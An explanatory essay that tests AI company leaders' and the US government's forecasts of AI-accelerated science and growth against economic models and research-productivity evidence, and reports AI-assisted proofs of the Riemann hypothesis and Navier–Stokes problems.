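# How Fast Will AI Change Science and the Economy? The "Golden Age" and "Intelligence Age" Forecasts and the Evidence for Them

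## What the forecasts claim, and how to measure them

Since 2024, the heads of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have forecast that AI will compress decades of scientific and economic progress into a few years. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls the coming period the "Intelligence Age". Researchers at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, write about a "golden age" of discovery. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects a "compressed 21st century" in biology and medicine. The United States government has set a similar target.

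These forecasts share a chain of reasoning in which AI systems become able to do the work of skilled researchers and research speeds up. Discoveries would lead to new medicines, machines and methods, and as people adopted them, output and living standards would rise. Not all forecasters commit to the whole chain. Some make claims about laboratory research, some about disease, and very few quantify the effect on the economy.

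### The texts and their dates

In *The Intelligence Age*, a blog post of 23 September 2024, Altman (2024) wrote that in the next couple of decades people will do things that would have seemed like magic to their grandparents. He thought it possible that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than humans, will exist in "a few thousand days", but added that it may take longer. In *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’ away*, Morris (2024) converted 2,000 days to 5.5 years and 5,000 days to just under 14. Counted from the date of the post, that range runs from March 2030 to June 2038. Altman expected "massive prosperity" to follow, and in time a space colony and the discovery of all of physics, but he gave no dates for these and no growth rate.

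Altman's second post, *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), is more specific about the near term. He wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that can work out novel insights, that 2027 may bring robots able to do tasks in the real world, and that intelligence and energy would become wildly abundant in the 2030s. "Singularity" is an older word for a point at which humans lose control of the pace of AI improvement; Fortune (2026) credits Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book with helping to popularise it. Altman describes a mild version, in which people in the 2030s still love their families and swim in lakes. Fortune (2025) placed him among those who expect a slow, or at least slowish, "takeoff", the term for the moment when AI begins to improve itself. He also wrote that the rate of progress would obviously be quite different if researchers could do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month",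 which would be 10 or 120 times today's speed. He did not say which, if either, he expects.

Amodei made the most exact forecast in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). The essay defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei expects that once such a system exists, 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine will take 5 to 10 years. He bases this on a small class of major discoveries, mostly tools for measuring or altering living things. He estimates that biologists make about one such discovery a year and thinks powerful AI could raise that rate at least tenfold.

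Amodei has since repeated the forecast with different dates. Observer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Believes A.I. Could Double Human Lifespans in 5 Years* (2025) reports that at Davos in January 2025 he guessed that AI broadly better than all humans at almost all things would arrive by 2026 or 2027. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year. Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* (2026) quotes a video for investors, released on 10 November 2026, in which he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past", and that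 he thought this would take less than a decade. NDTV reported that drug company executives rejected the timetable.

*A new golden age of discovery*, a 2024 DeepMind essay by Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, is more cautious than its title. They start from a slowdown, in which productivity growth has fallen in much of the world while the US scientific workforce has grown more than sevenfold in half a century. They argue that AI suits the problems of scale and complexity that now hold scientists back, and that it can speed up future progress. They give no date for this central claim. They also say that the benefits are not guaranteed, and that the AI assistants of 2024 made a relatively small contribution to a narrow range of scientific tasks.

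Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has gone much further in interviews. *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy" Starting in Five Years* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that he gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI at or above human level, within five to ten years. He thought an era of "maximum human flourishing" would follow, beginning in 2030. According to NDTV, he also suggested that AI could cut a decade of drug discovery to weeks and bring cures for all diseases within a decade.

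On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to join the government's supercomputers, laboratories and datasets with AI. The Department of Energy (2025) said the mission would double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. On its *Genesis Mission* page, the department now describes the goal as doubling "American research and innovation". In June 2026 the department's Darío Gil spoke of the country's "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine" (Nextgov, *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade*, 2026). None of these statements includes a statistic for measuring the doubling. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has urged Congress to require clarity on the mission's concrete goals.

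The economist Noah Smith argued in an October 2026 essay in his newsletter, Noahpinion, that AI removes the limit on the number of researchers, since anyone with chips and data centres can run more AI researchers. He expects the next few decades to be an extraordinary time for science, but thinks it is far too early to tell how much AI will raise economy-wide productivity growth. He also allows that the golden age might end in diminishing returns.

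### When AI arrives, and how fast the world changes afterwards

Each forecaster who gives a date makes two predictions: when AI will reach some level of ability, and how fast the world will change after that. One can be wrong even if the other is right. For example, rapidly rising AI test scores help in estimating when AI will reach that level, but they are of little use in estimating how long a cancer trial will take.

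Amodei's 2024 essay separates when powerful AI will arrive from how fast progress will follow. He thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later, but his 5 to 10 years begin only when it exists. If it arrives in 2027, he predicts a century's worth of progress in biology by some point between 2032 and 2037. If it arrives in 2040, the window moves to 2045–2050, and his claim about speed doesn't change. This is a conditional forecast, which predicts what will happen if something else happens first. It is a fair way to reason, but nobody can show that the forecast is wrong until people agree that powerful AI exists, and they could easily disagree about whether a system is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner".

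The November 2026 remark is a different and stronger claim. "Less than a decade" from that video ends in November 2036, regardless of when powerful AI arrives. In the essay, Amodei wrote that his whole list of medical advances could be achieved in 7 to 12 years on an aggressive timeline, which means 2031 to 2036, so the remark agrees with the essay only if AI arrives early. The two claims also cover different outcomes. The essay's forecast is about progress in biology and medicine, while a disease becomes a relic only after treatments have reached nearly everyone who needs them. Amodei wrote in 2024 that developing a cure is different from eradicating the disease.

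For Hassabis's forecast, the chance of AGI has to be multiplied by the chance that flourishing follows it. He gives even odds of AGI within five to ten years of mid-2025, which means even odds by 2035 if we use the later date. Even if flourishing were certain to follow AGI at once, the chance that it had begun by 2035 would be only one half, assuming it can come only through AGI. The chance for 2030 could not be higher. His statement that flourishing will begin in 2030 uses the early end of his own range.

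Altman wrote in his second post that the takeoff had already begun and that the singularity happens bit by bit, so his forecast has no single starting event. The Genesis Mission's ten-year period also doesn't depend on AI reaching a particular capability. It started with the announcement and ends in November 2035.

### Output, productivity and growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Economists remove the effect of inflation to get real GDP, and the growth rate is the percentage change in real GDP from one year to the next. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain. Economists use it as a gauge of technology and efficiency, although errors in measuring the other items end up in it too. In the usual accounting:

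TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour's share of income × growth of hours worked)

Labour productivity growth can rise while TFP growth stays the same, as an invented example shows. Suppose capital earns a third of income and labour two thirds. If output grows 3% in a year, capital 4% and hours 1%, labour productivity rises about 2% and TFP rises 3 − 1.33 − 0.67 = 1%. If companies then build data centres so fast that capital grows 7% and output 4%, while hours still grow 1%, labour productivity rises about 3%, but TFP again rises 4 − 2.33 − 0.67 = 1%. The extra growth comes entirely from workers having more equipment. A forecast of faster technological progress is therefore correct only if TFP growth rises.

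Growth compounds, so modest differences in the yearly rate become very large differences in output. Output that grows at a rate *g* for *n* years multiplies by (1 + *g*)^*n*, and it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 2% a year, roughly the rate in rich countries, output doubles in 35 years and multiplies by 7.2 in a century. Fitting that century of growth into ten years would take about 22% a year. Economists call growth explosive when it is about ten times today's rate, which for world output usually means 30% a year or more.

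| Yearly growth | Time to double | Output after ten years | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | × 1.2 | Rich-country growth |
| 7.2% | 10 years | × 2 | A doubling within a decade |
| 10.4% | 7 years | × 2.7 | 50 years of 2% growth in ten |
| 22% | 3.5 years | × 7.2 | 100 years in ten, or 50 in five |
| 30% | 2.6 years | × 14 | Explosive growth |
| 49% | 1.7 years | × 52 | 100 years in five |

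Amodei has not applied his compression to the whole economy, where it would mean growth of between 10% and 49% a year. He is less confident about economic growth than about inventing technology, because human constraints limit growth more. He gives one growth figure, 20% a year for poorer countries, and calls it a "dream scenario" and perhaps a goal to aim for. In the essay he puts GDP per person at about $2,000 in Sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Ten years of 20% growth, with no growth in population, would raise the $2,000 to about $12,400.

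### Why faster science can leave GDP where it was

If we apply the same conversion to Altman's decade of research in a month, output multiplies by almost eleven every year. Nobody forecasts that, and the absurd result shows that research speed and economic growth are separate quantities.

GDP records what people pay for. Griffin and colleagues report that finding the structure of a single protein by x-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000. The database of AlphaFold, DeepMind's structure-prediction system, offers 200 million predicted structures for free. At $100,000 each, they would cost $20 trillion, about two thirds of annual US output, yet a free download adds next to nothing to GDP. The comparison is imperfect, because a prediction is not a measurement and no one would have bought 200 million of them. The problem is even more acute in medicine, where a cheap cure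 that replaces decades of paid treatment can lower recorded spending while leaving everyone better off. A compressed century of biology might therefore appear in death rates long before it appeared in the national accounts.

Research is also a small part of the economy. Gil's figure of a trillion dollars a year is roughly a thirtieth of American GDP. Doubling what that money yields would eventually matter enormously, but the gain would reach GDP only as firms turned results into products and customers adopted them, which can take decades. More research may not speed up growth either. In the slowdown that the DeepMind paper starts from, the number of scientists grew sevenfold without faster productivity growth. GDP can also move for reasons unrelated to discovery. Building a data centre, for example, counts as investment in the year of construction, whether or not anyone later discovers anything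 with it.

A forecast about science needs a measure taken from science. The closest one in these texts is Amodei's count of major discoveries, which is about one a year now and would be ten or more a year if he is right. Experts would disagree about which discoveries qualify, but they could at least discuss specific cases.

### Who gains if people believe the forecasts

Most of these forecasters sell AI or raise money for it. Amodei made his remark about diseases in a pitch to investors nine days before Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq. The listing and a private placement together raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At the offer price, Anthropic's seven founders held shares worth nearly $150 billion, by a Reuters calculation reported in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq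 debut* (2026). Kalinic, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* (2026), quotes a biotech executive who called such statements insane things to say to people buying shares. Kalinic also cites an August 2026 post in which Amodei called "AI will cure cancer" a cliché that most people find deceptive.

Altman published "The Intelligence Age" while OpenAI was reportedly raising more than $6 billion, VentureBeat noted at the time. OpenAI is now expected to go public as early as 2027 and is reportedly seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Even Faster, Please!, a friendly pro-growth newsletter, called Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (2025). Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that they write from the perspective of a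 private laboratory. The Department of Energy has a budget to defend, and Gil went straight from the doubling goal to the need for new supercomputers.

A financial interest doesn't make the forecasts false. Amodei published his biology forecast two years before the listing, though Anthropic was also raising private money in that period. He said one reason he had said so little about the benefits before was that he disliked "talking your book". The interest matters most when a claim is vague, because a company can raise money now on a promise that no one will ever be able to check. The table below states each claim in a form that can be checked. Where the forecaster named no measure, the one given is a suggestion.

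| Claim | Measure | Date | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2024: superintelligence in a few thousand days | AI well beyond the best humans in most fields; no agreed test | March 2030 to June 2038 | No such system by mid-2038, though he allowed that it may take longer |
| Altman, 2025: novel insights, then working robots | Results that outside experts confirm as new; robots doing paid work without constant help | End of 2026; end of 2027 | Neither by its date; the robot claim is only a "may" |
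| Altman, 2025: abundant intelligence and energy | Prices of computing and electricity; real GDP growth | The 2030s | Energy no cheaper and growth still near 2% in 2039 |
| Griffin and colleagues, 2024: AI shortens the time that scientific progress takes | Time and cost per confirmed result; later, TFP growth | None | Ever more researchers per advance, even where AI use is heavy |
| Hassabis, via Wilkins, 2025: even odds of AGI, then flourishing from 2030 | AI at human level across most mental work | 2030 to 2035 | No AGI by mid-2035, but only weakly, since he gave a miss the same odds |
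| Amodei, 2024: 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 | Major discoveries per year, from about one to ten or more | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Ten years of powerful AI with discoveries well short of a tenfold rise |
| Amodei, via Financial Express, 2026: four groups of disease become relics | Deaths and new cases in each group | Before November 2036 | Any of the four still a major cause of death or disability |
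| Department of Energy, 2025: productivity of US science doubles | Undefined; output per research dollar would need to rise 7.2% a year | November 2035 | Less than a doubling on a measure fixed in advance |
| Noahpinion, 2026: a golden age of science | Research output per scientist; TFP growth is left open | The next few decades | No lasting rise in research output by the 2040s |

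## How much cheap intelligence can speed up research

Amodei's forecast of a tenfold rise in major biological discoveries depends on how much faster research goes when more and better thinking is available and everything else stays the same. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence, after the economic idea of returns to labour or capital. In his example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, it gains little by hiring more pilots. Research needs cells, animals, instruments, patients and permits as well as thinking. If AI makes thinking nearly free, the supply of those other things will limit how fast research goes.

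### What limits intelligence, in Amodei's account

Amodei lists five limiting factors:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and being cleverer would not help much.
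- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so even a vastly better computer can predict only slightly further ahead.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and institutions slow things down, clinical trial rules among them.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

He expects most of these limits to loosen with time. For example, AI might develop a cell culture that replaces an animal experiment, or help build a bigger particle accelerator faster. Physical laws will not loosen, and more intelligence may do little to ease human constraints. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* points out that people have had creative ideas for fixing American healthcare for decades but lacked the political will.

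Amodei argues that biology can get past the first three limits through those major discoveries, which he thinks come about once a year and drive more than half of all progress in the field. They include the gene-editing tool CRISPR, genome sequencing, and optogenetics, a technique that makes a neuron fire when light shines on it. Such tools matter so much because they supply missing data and make biology's complexity easier to handle. Both of his figures are guesses, and the second affects the forecast more than he acknowledges. If these discoveries drive half of progress and only they speed up tenfold, biology as a whole speeds up 5.5 times (half of 10 plus half of 1), and ten years bring 55 years of progress. To get the full century, he needs the other half to speed up too, and he assumes it will because it mostly follows from the big discoveries.

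### Is talent the limit, or experiments?

The tenfold figure also requires that a shortage of talent now limits these discoveries more than a shortage of experiments does. Amodei gives three reasons for thinking so.

A tiny number of researchers make the discoveries, often repeatedly, which he takes as a sign of skill rather than random search. Skill surely matters, but a scientist with one big discovery also attracts money, equipment and good students, which make another discovery more likely. We would see much the same pattern if well-equipped laboratories, rather than skill, were scarce.

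He also argues that scientists could have made many discoveries years earlier. He writes that biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. This is probably his best evidence, but biologists spent much of that time working out what CRISPR did. In 1987 they saw unexplained repeats in bacterial DNA, and experiments didn't confirm until 2007 that bacteria use them to fight viruses. Cleverer people might have thought of those experiments sooner, but they would still have had to run them.

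His remaining reason is that successful projects are often scrappy or began as afterthoughts, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than massive funding. But science has far more small projects than large ones, so small projects would produce many of the discoveries even if each were unlikely to succeed. A fair test would count the failures too. And genome sequencing, which is on his own list, owes much to the Human Genome Project, a government programme that cost billions of dollars.

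Some statistical evidence also points the other way. *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* (Ekerdt, 2024) attributes at least 77% of the growth of ideas since the early 1960s to inputs to research and development (R&D) other than researchers. This estimate covers R&D in general, not breakthroughs in biology. It also attributes most of the growth to whichever inputs grew most, and the other inputs grew much faster than the research workforce, so it cannot show what a sudden, large increase in talent would have done. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that experiments and equipment are a minor constraint.

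### Amdahl's law

A simple formula shows how much a project gains when only part of it gets faster. It carries the name of Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who made the point in 1967 about machines with many processors. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI speeds up a share *p* of it by a factor *k*. That share now takes *p*/*k*. The rest still takes 1 − *p*. The new total is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*, and the speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

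speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

If thinking is 40% of a project's time and AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, the project takes 0.6 + 0.004 = 0.604 of its original time, so it goes only 1.66 times faster. Making the thinking instantaneous would raise this to 1.67, because the other 60% of the time would not change.

| Share of the project that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantaneous |
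|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A tenfold speed-up of a single project therefore requires *p* to be at least 90%, even if thinking is instantaneous. If thinking is 100 times faster, *p* has to be about 91%. Few wet-laboratory projects have a *p* that high, though a mathematical proof or a piece of software might.

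There are two ways around the formula's limit, and Amodei uses both. One is to run fewer experiments. He notes that AI could design better experiments and learn more from the first round, so that the next can focus on the key questions. In the example above, where thinking is already 100 times faster, AI would have to cut laboratory time by 84% to make the whole project ten times faster. That is a large cut, but not an absurd one in a field where most experiments fail.

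Economists describe this trade with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Amdahl's law is mathematically the same as a standard production function with an elasticity of 0.5. If thinking keeps its 40% weight and becomes 100 times more plentiful, output rises 1.66 times at an elasticity of 0.5, about 3.1 times at 0.75 and 6.3 times at 1. At any elasticity below 1, output has a ceiling, however much thinking is available. Ekerdt's estimates favour a value below 1 for researchers and capital in R&D, which means the two work better together than as replacements for each other. But his data come from human researchers, and an AI that could simulate a cell accurately might replace experiments far more easily than people can.

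The other way around this limit is to run more projects at once, since Amdahl's law restricts only how much faster each project can go. Amodei thinks many major discoveries, perhaps most, are independent of one another. If so, ten times as many projects would yield ten times as many discoveries a year, even if no single project went faster.

This explains why Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though the first is at least as fast on average. Experiments take a minimum amount of time, and researchers must repeat them a certain number of times to learn what logic alone won't tell them. Five one-year mouse studies done in sequence take five years, however many such sequences run in parallel. Running a thousand sequences also requires a thousand times the mice, microscopes and human or robotic labour. Amodei allows for AI that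 directs lab robots or tells people which experiments to run, but he doesn't estimate how many more laboratories his tenfold rise would take, or who would build them.

### Why constant progress takes ever more research

The record of the last century suggests another obstacle, which is that each new idea may cost more than the last. Economists capture this with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of technological progress from research effort and the stock of existing knowledge. The version that Ekerdt and Wu (2026) use in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* is:

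Ȧ = χ · A^φ · Z^λ

- *A* is the stock of ideas, and *Ȧ* is the flow of new ones per year.
- *Z* is research input: the number of researchers, adjusted for their ability.
- *χ* (chi) is a constant that sets the scale.
- *φ* (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. Above zero, old ideas help researchers find new ones. Below zero, earlier researchers have already taken the easy ones.
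- *λ* (lambda) measures how well extra researchers add up. At 1, twice the input yields twice the ideas. Below 1, some researchers duplicate each other's work.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of ideas, χ · A^(φ−1) · Z^λ. Models of this type assume φ is less than 1, so A^(φ−1) shrinks as knowledge accumulates, and growth slows unless *Z* keeps rising. In the long run, growth settles at λ*n*/(1 − φ), where *n* is the growth rate of the labour force. If the population stayed constant, growth would fall toward zero. AI matters in this model because it would let research input grow without more people.

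*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known empirical estimate of how fast research input has to rise. It treats growth as the product of the effective number of researchers and their research productivity. For each industry or product, it calculates productivity by measuring how fast some outcome improves and dividing by the research effort behind it. For the economy as a whole, effort means R&D-type spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker, so it covers laboratories and equipment as well as salaries.

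Computer chips are their clearest case. Chip density has kept doubling at the pace known as Moore's law, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Crop yields have also kept growing only because agricultural research expanded substantially, according to an essay from the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries. In medicine, American life expectancy has risen by about two years a decade since 1950. But Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that research productivity there fell about 5% a year, so the effective number of researchers had to rise almost 16-fold. Across 15,000 companies, research productivity fell 9% a year, so companies needed 15 times as many researchers as 30 years earlier to achieve the same growth.

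For the United States economy as a whole, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant, according to Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity?* (2020). Nintil, a blog on science and technology, cites a follow-up by Böing and Hünermund that applied the same method outside the United States and also found ideas getting harder to find.

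Research effort that doubles every 13 years grows about 200-fold in a century. If biology followed the same rule, compressing that century into ten years would require progress ten times as fast throughout. Research effort would then have to be ten times today's level at the start of the decade and about 2,000 times today's level at the end. This is a rough estimate that assumes researchers don't duplicate each other's work.

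AI might be able to supply the thinking needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. Two million copies of an AI working at 100 times human speed would do the thinking of 200 million people, 2,000 times as much as a field of 100,000 researchers. But the research effort that Bloom and colleagues measure includes laboratories, and nobody expects 2,000 times as many laboratories in a decade. That much progress in a decade would be possible only if AI also replaced most of the physical work.

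Some economists dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study that follows the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of R&D are rising in those data, and a firm's patents are still associated with higher labour productivity about as strongly as before. But firms' growth has declined once the researchers control for ideas. Patents are an unreliable measure of ideas, since firms can split one idea into several patents or patent trivial ones. If the finding holds, though, the growth slowdown comes from something other than the discovery of ideas, which is encouraging for AI-driven research but discouraging for AI-driven growth.

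### What changes when researchers can be copied

Smith argued in Noahpinion that AI removes several causes of the slowdown. A country that wants ten times as many human researchers has to recruit less able people, whereas an AI company can run more copies of its best model. Human scientists take decades to train and then years to reach the frontier of a field. By then, Smith says, many are too old to have novel ideas. An AI can read the literature almost instantly and switch fields easily. Its copies can work on different questions in parallel and combine methods from more fields than any one person knows.

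Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimated in an earlier draft of their paper that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. (Smith quotes a range of 37% to 53%.) The share of the labour force in research roughly tripled over this period, mainly because far more people went to college. Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from earnings. People who leave research earn less than the researchers who stay, which suggests that people on the margin between research and other work are less able than the average researcher.

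Earnings are a crude guide to talent for discovery, so Ekerdt and Wu's 2026 appendix adds other evidence. Scientists and engineers from a younger generation score lower on a standard aptitude test than those from an older one, while other workers show no such change. Inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s receive roughly 40% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the citation gap could partly reflect experience, especially if new inventors now have more to learn before they can contribute.

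If the required research effort doubles every 13 years, it doubled more than four times between 1960 and 2017. The halving of researchers' ability accounts for about one of those doublings, so AI that reversed this decline would leave the rest in place. Ekerdt and Wu's model gives ability more weight. Once they separate it from the permanent difficulty of finding ideas, the predicted long-run growth rate rises by a factor of 1.85, or half a percentage point a year. That is a substantial correction, but it is far short of a century of progress in a decade. The case for that forecast has to rest on the number and speed of AI researchers.

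Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, a tenfold rise in the rate of discovery takes a hundredfold rise in research input. Nobody knows what λ would be for AI. Copies of one model share the same training and may tend to have the same ideas, which would lower λ. But they can also divide up the work and share results instantly, which competing human laboratories rarely do. Smith describes an OpenAI project in which thousands of agents each studied the effect of disrupting one gene in the mouse brain. OpenAI's team estimated that people would have needed months to a year for the same analysis. The task was close to ideal for parallel work because it divides cleanly. Its output was a list of priorities for further experiments.

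Smith also expects AI to nearly eliminate the time that theory takes, but this may not speed up research much. He describes theory as a typically short part of the scientific cycle, and reports that Watson and Crick needed about a year to work out the shape of DNA once they had the data. By Amdahl's law, removing a short step shortens a long project only slightly. Smith concedes that human researchers may remain necessary for open-ended conceptual work, where AI has improved more slowly, although he would bet against this lasting.

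Other critics think Amodei's forecast is far too slow. In the comments on his essay at LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated the future of AI, one reader objected that he seems to assume a million AIs would stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years, and gives no reason why they would stop improving. If AI beats top human experts in 2027 and humanity then goes as fast as it can, this reader expects energy production to grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035. That would take a doubling about every three months for eight years. Others were more moderate. One doubted that anybody could be sure the bottlenecks would remain after many times more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever spent on any topic. Another thought that human-like robots alone could speed up experiments at least tenfold.

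Amodei anticipated the objection in a footnote. He thinks AI probably will help to build better AI, but that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit the effect on the rest of science. He is right about the arithmetic, since raising *k* from 100 to 10,000 in the 40% example increases the speed-up only from 1.66 to 1.67. To refute him, his critics would have to show that a smarter AI would also shorten the physical part of research. Robots that work day and night would reduce the hours people now spend handling samples, but a culture would still take weeks to grow, unless a better method made the culture unnecessary. Amodei accepts that such methods will come, so he and his critics disagree mainly about how quickly.

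## Evidence from mathematics and the research literature

AI should speed up research most in mathematics. Nearly all of a mathematical project is thinking, so Amdahl's law puts almost no limit on the speedup. Mathematicians don't need to run experiments on cells or patients, and a computer can check a finished proof. Between September and November 2026, AI systems produced proofs for two of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

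### How a computer checks a proof

Formal verification means rewriting a proof as code so that a program can check every step. Most mathematicians who do this use the programming language Lean, partly because its library, Mathlib, already holds a large body of verified mathematics (Taylor, 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*). A small part of Lean called the kernel does the checking. It works from basic logical axioms and looks for gaps, without the statistical guesswork of an AI model (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

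The kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the statement in the code. Someone still has to check that the statement is the right one. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Buzzard's short Lean version looks right but allows the numbers to be zero, and since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any proof of it. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a statement that is accidentally too easy can have a valid proof.

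Until recently, formal verification was too slow for everyday use. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, from August 2025, the mathematician Floris van Doorn estimated that formalising a one-page textbook proof took several days or even weeks. SiliconANGLE reports that in 2026 Anthropic, by its own account, took 11 days to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had expected to take several years. If "several" means three, that is about 100 times faster than expected. Taylor now offers instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

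### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from a well-understood set, all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line. The function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, and if he was right, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the Riemann hypothesis one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, with $1 million for each solution.

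Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found a partial result. Levent Alpöge, one of two company mathematicians who examined that result, then worked with Claude for about six weeks on a new approach. The work ran from 6 October, when OpenAI published a related argument, to 16 November, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* in the newsletter thezvi.

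Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* traces the underlying idea to 1969, when Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the problem, and he chose the approach. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end.

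On 20 November he released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared it correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have made it easier to suit the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, a worthwhile precaution because Lean has had a bug in its logic before.

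MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). His checks also covered a generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, though not for every wider family. The communities' joint statement certifies only the original hypothesis. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

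All this makes an error very unlikely, but nobody yet understands the whole argument. Alpöge has admitted that he does not, and that his summary of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense". Rubinstein has published a draft explanation, but according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by December 2026 no journal had published a complete account that people can read.

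Mathematicians can use the result even if they don't understand the proof. They can now drop the condition "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" from the many theorems that carried it, but they lose the insight that a readable proof would bring. In International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Hector Pasten says that a correct and understood proof would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics. The hypothesis has no immediate practical applications.

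The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, for procedural reasons. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, so it could not consider a prize before December 2028. Martin Bridson, its president, says the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The institute has not decided whether Alpöge should receive the money.

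Forecasters had expected a proof to take much longer. According to thezvi, the expected date on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s as recently as July 2026 and was still 2035 just before the announcement.

### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Clay problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that an internal AI system had proved that it can, and published a written proof and a Lean version. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but have learned very little from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks it could help the field after "some serious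 re-writing".

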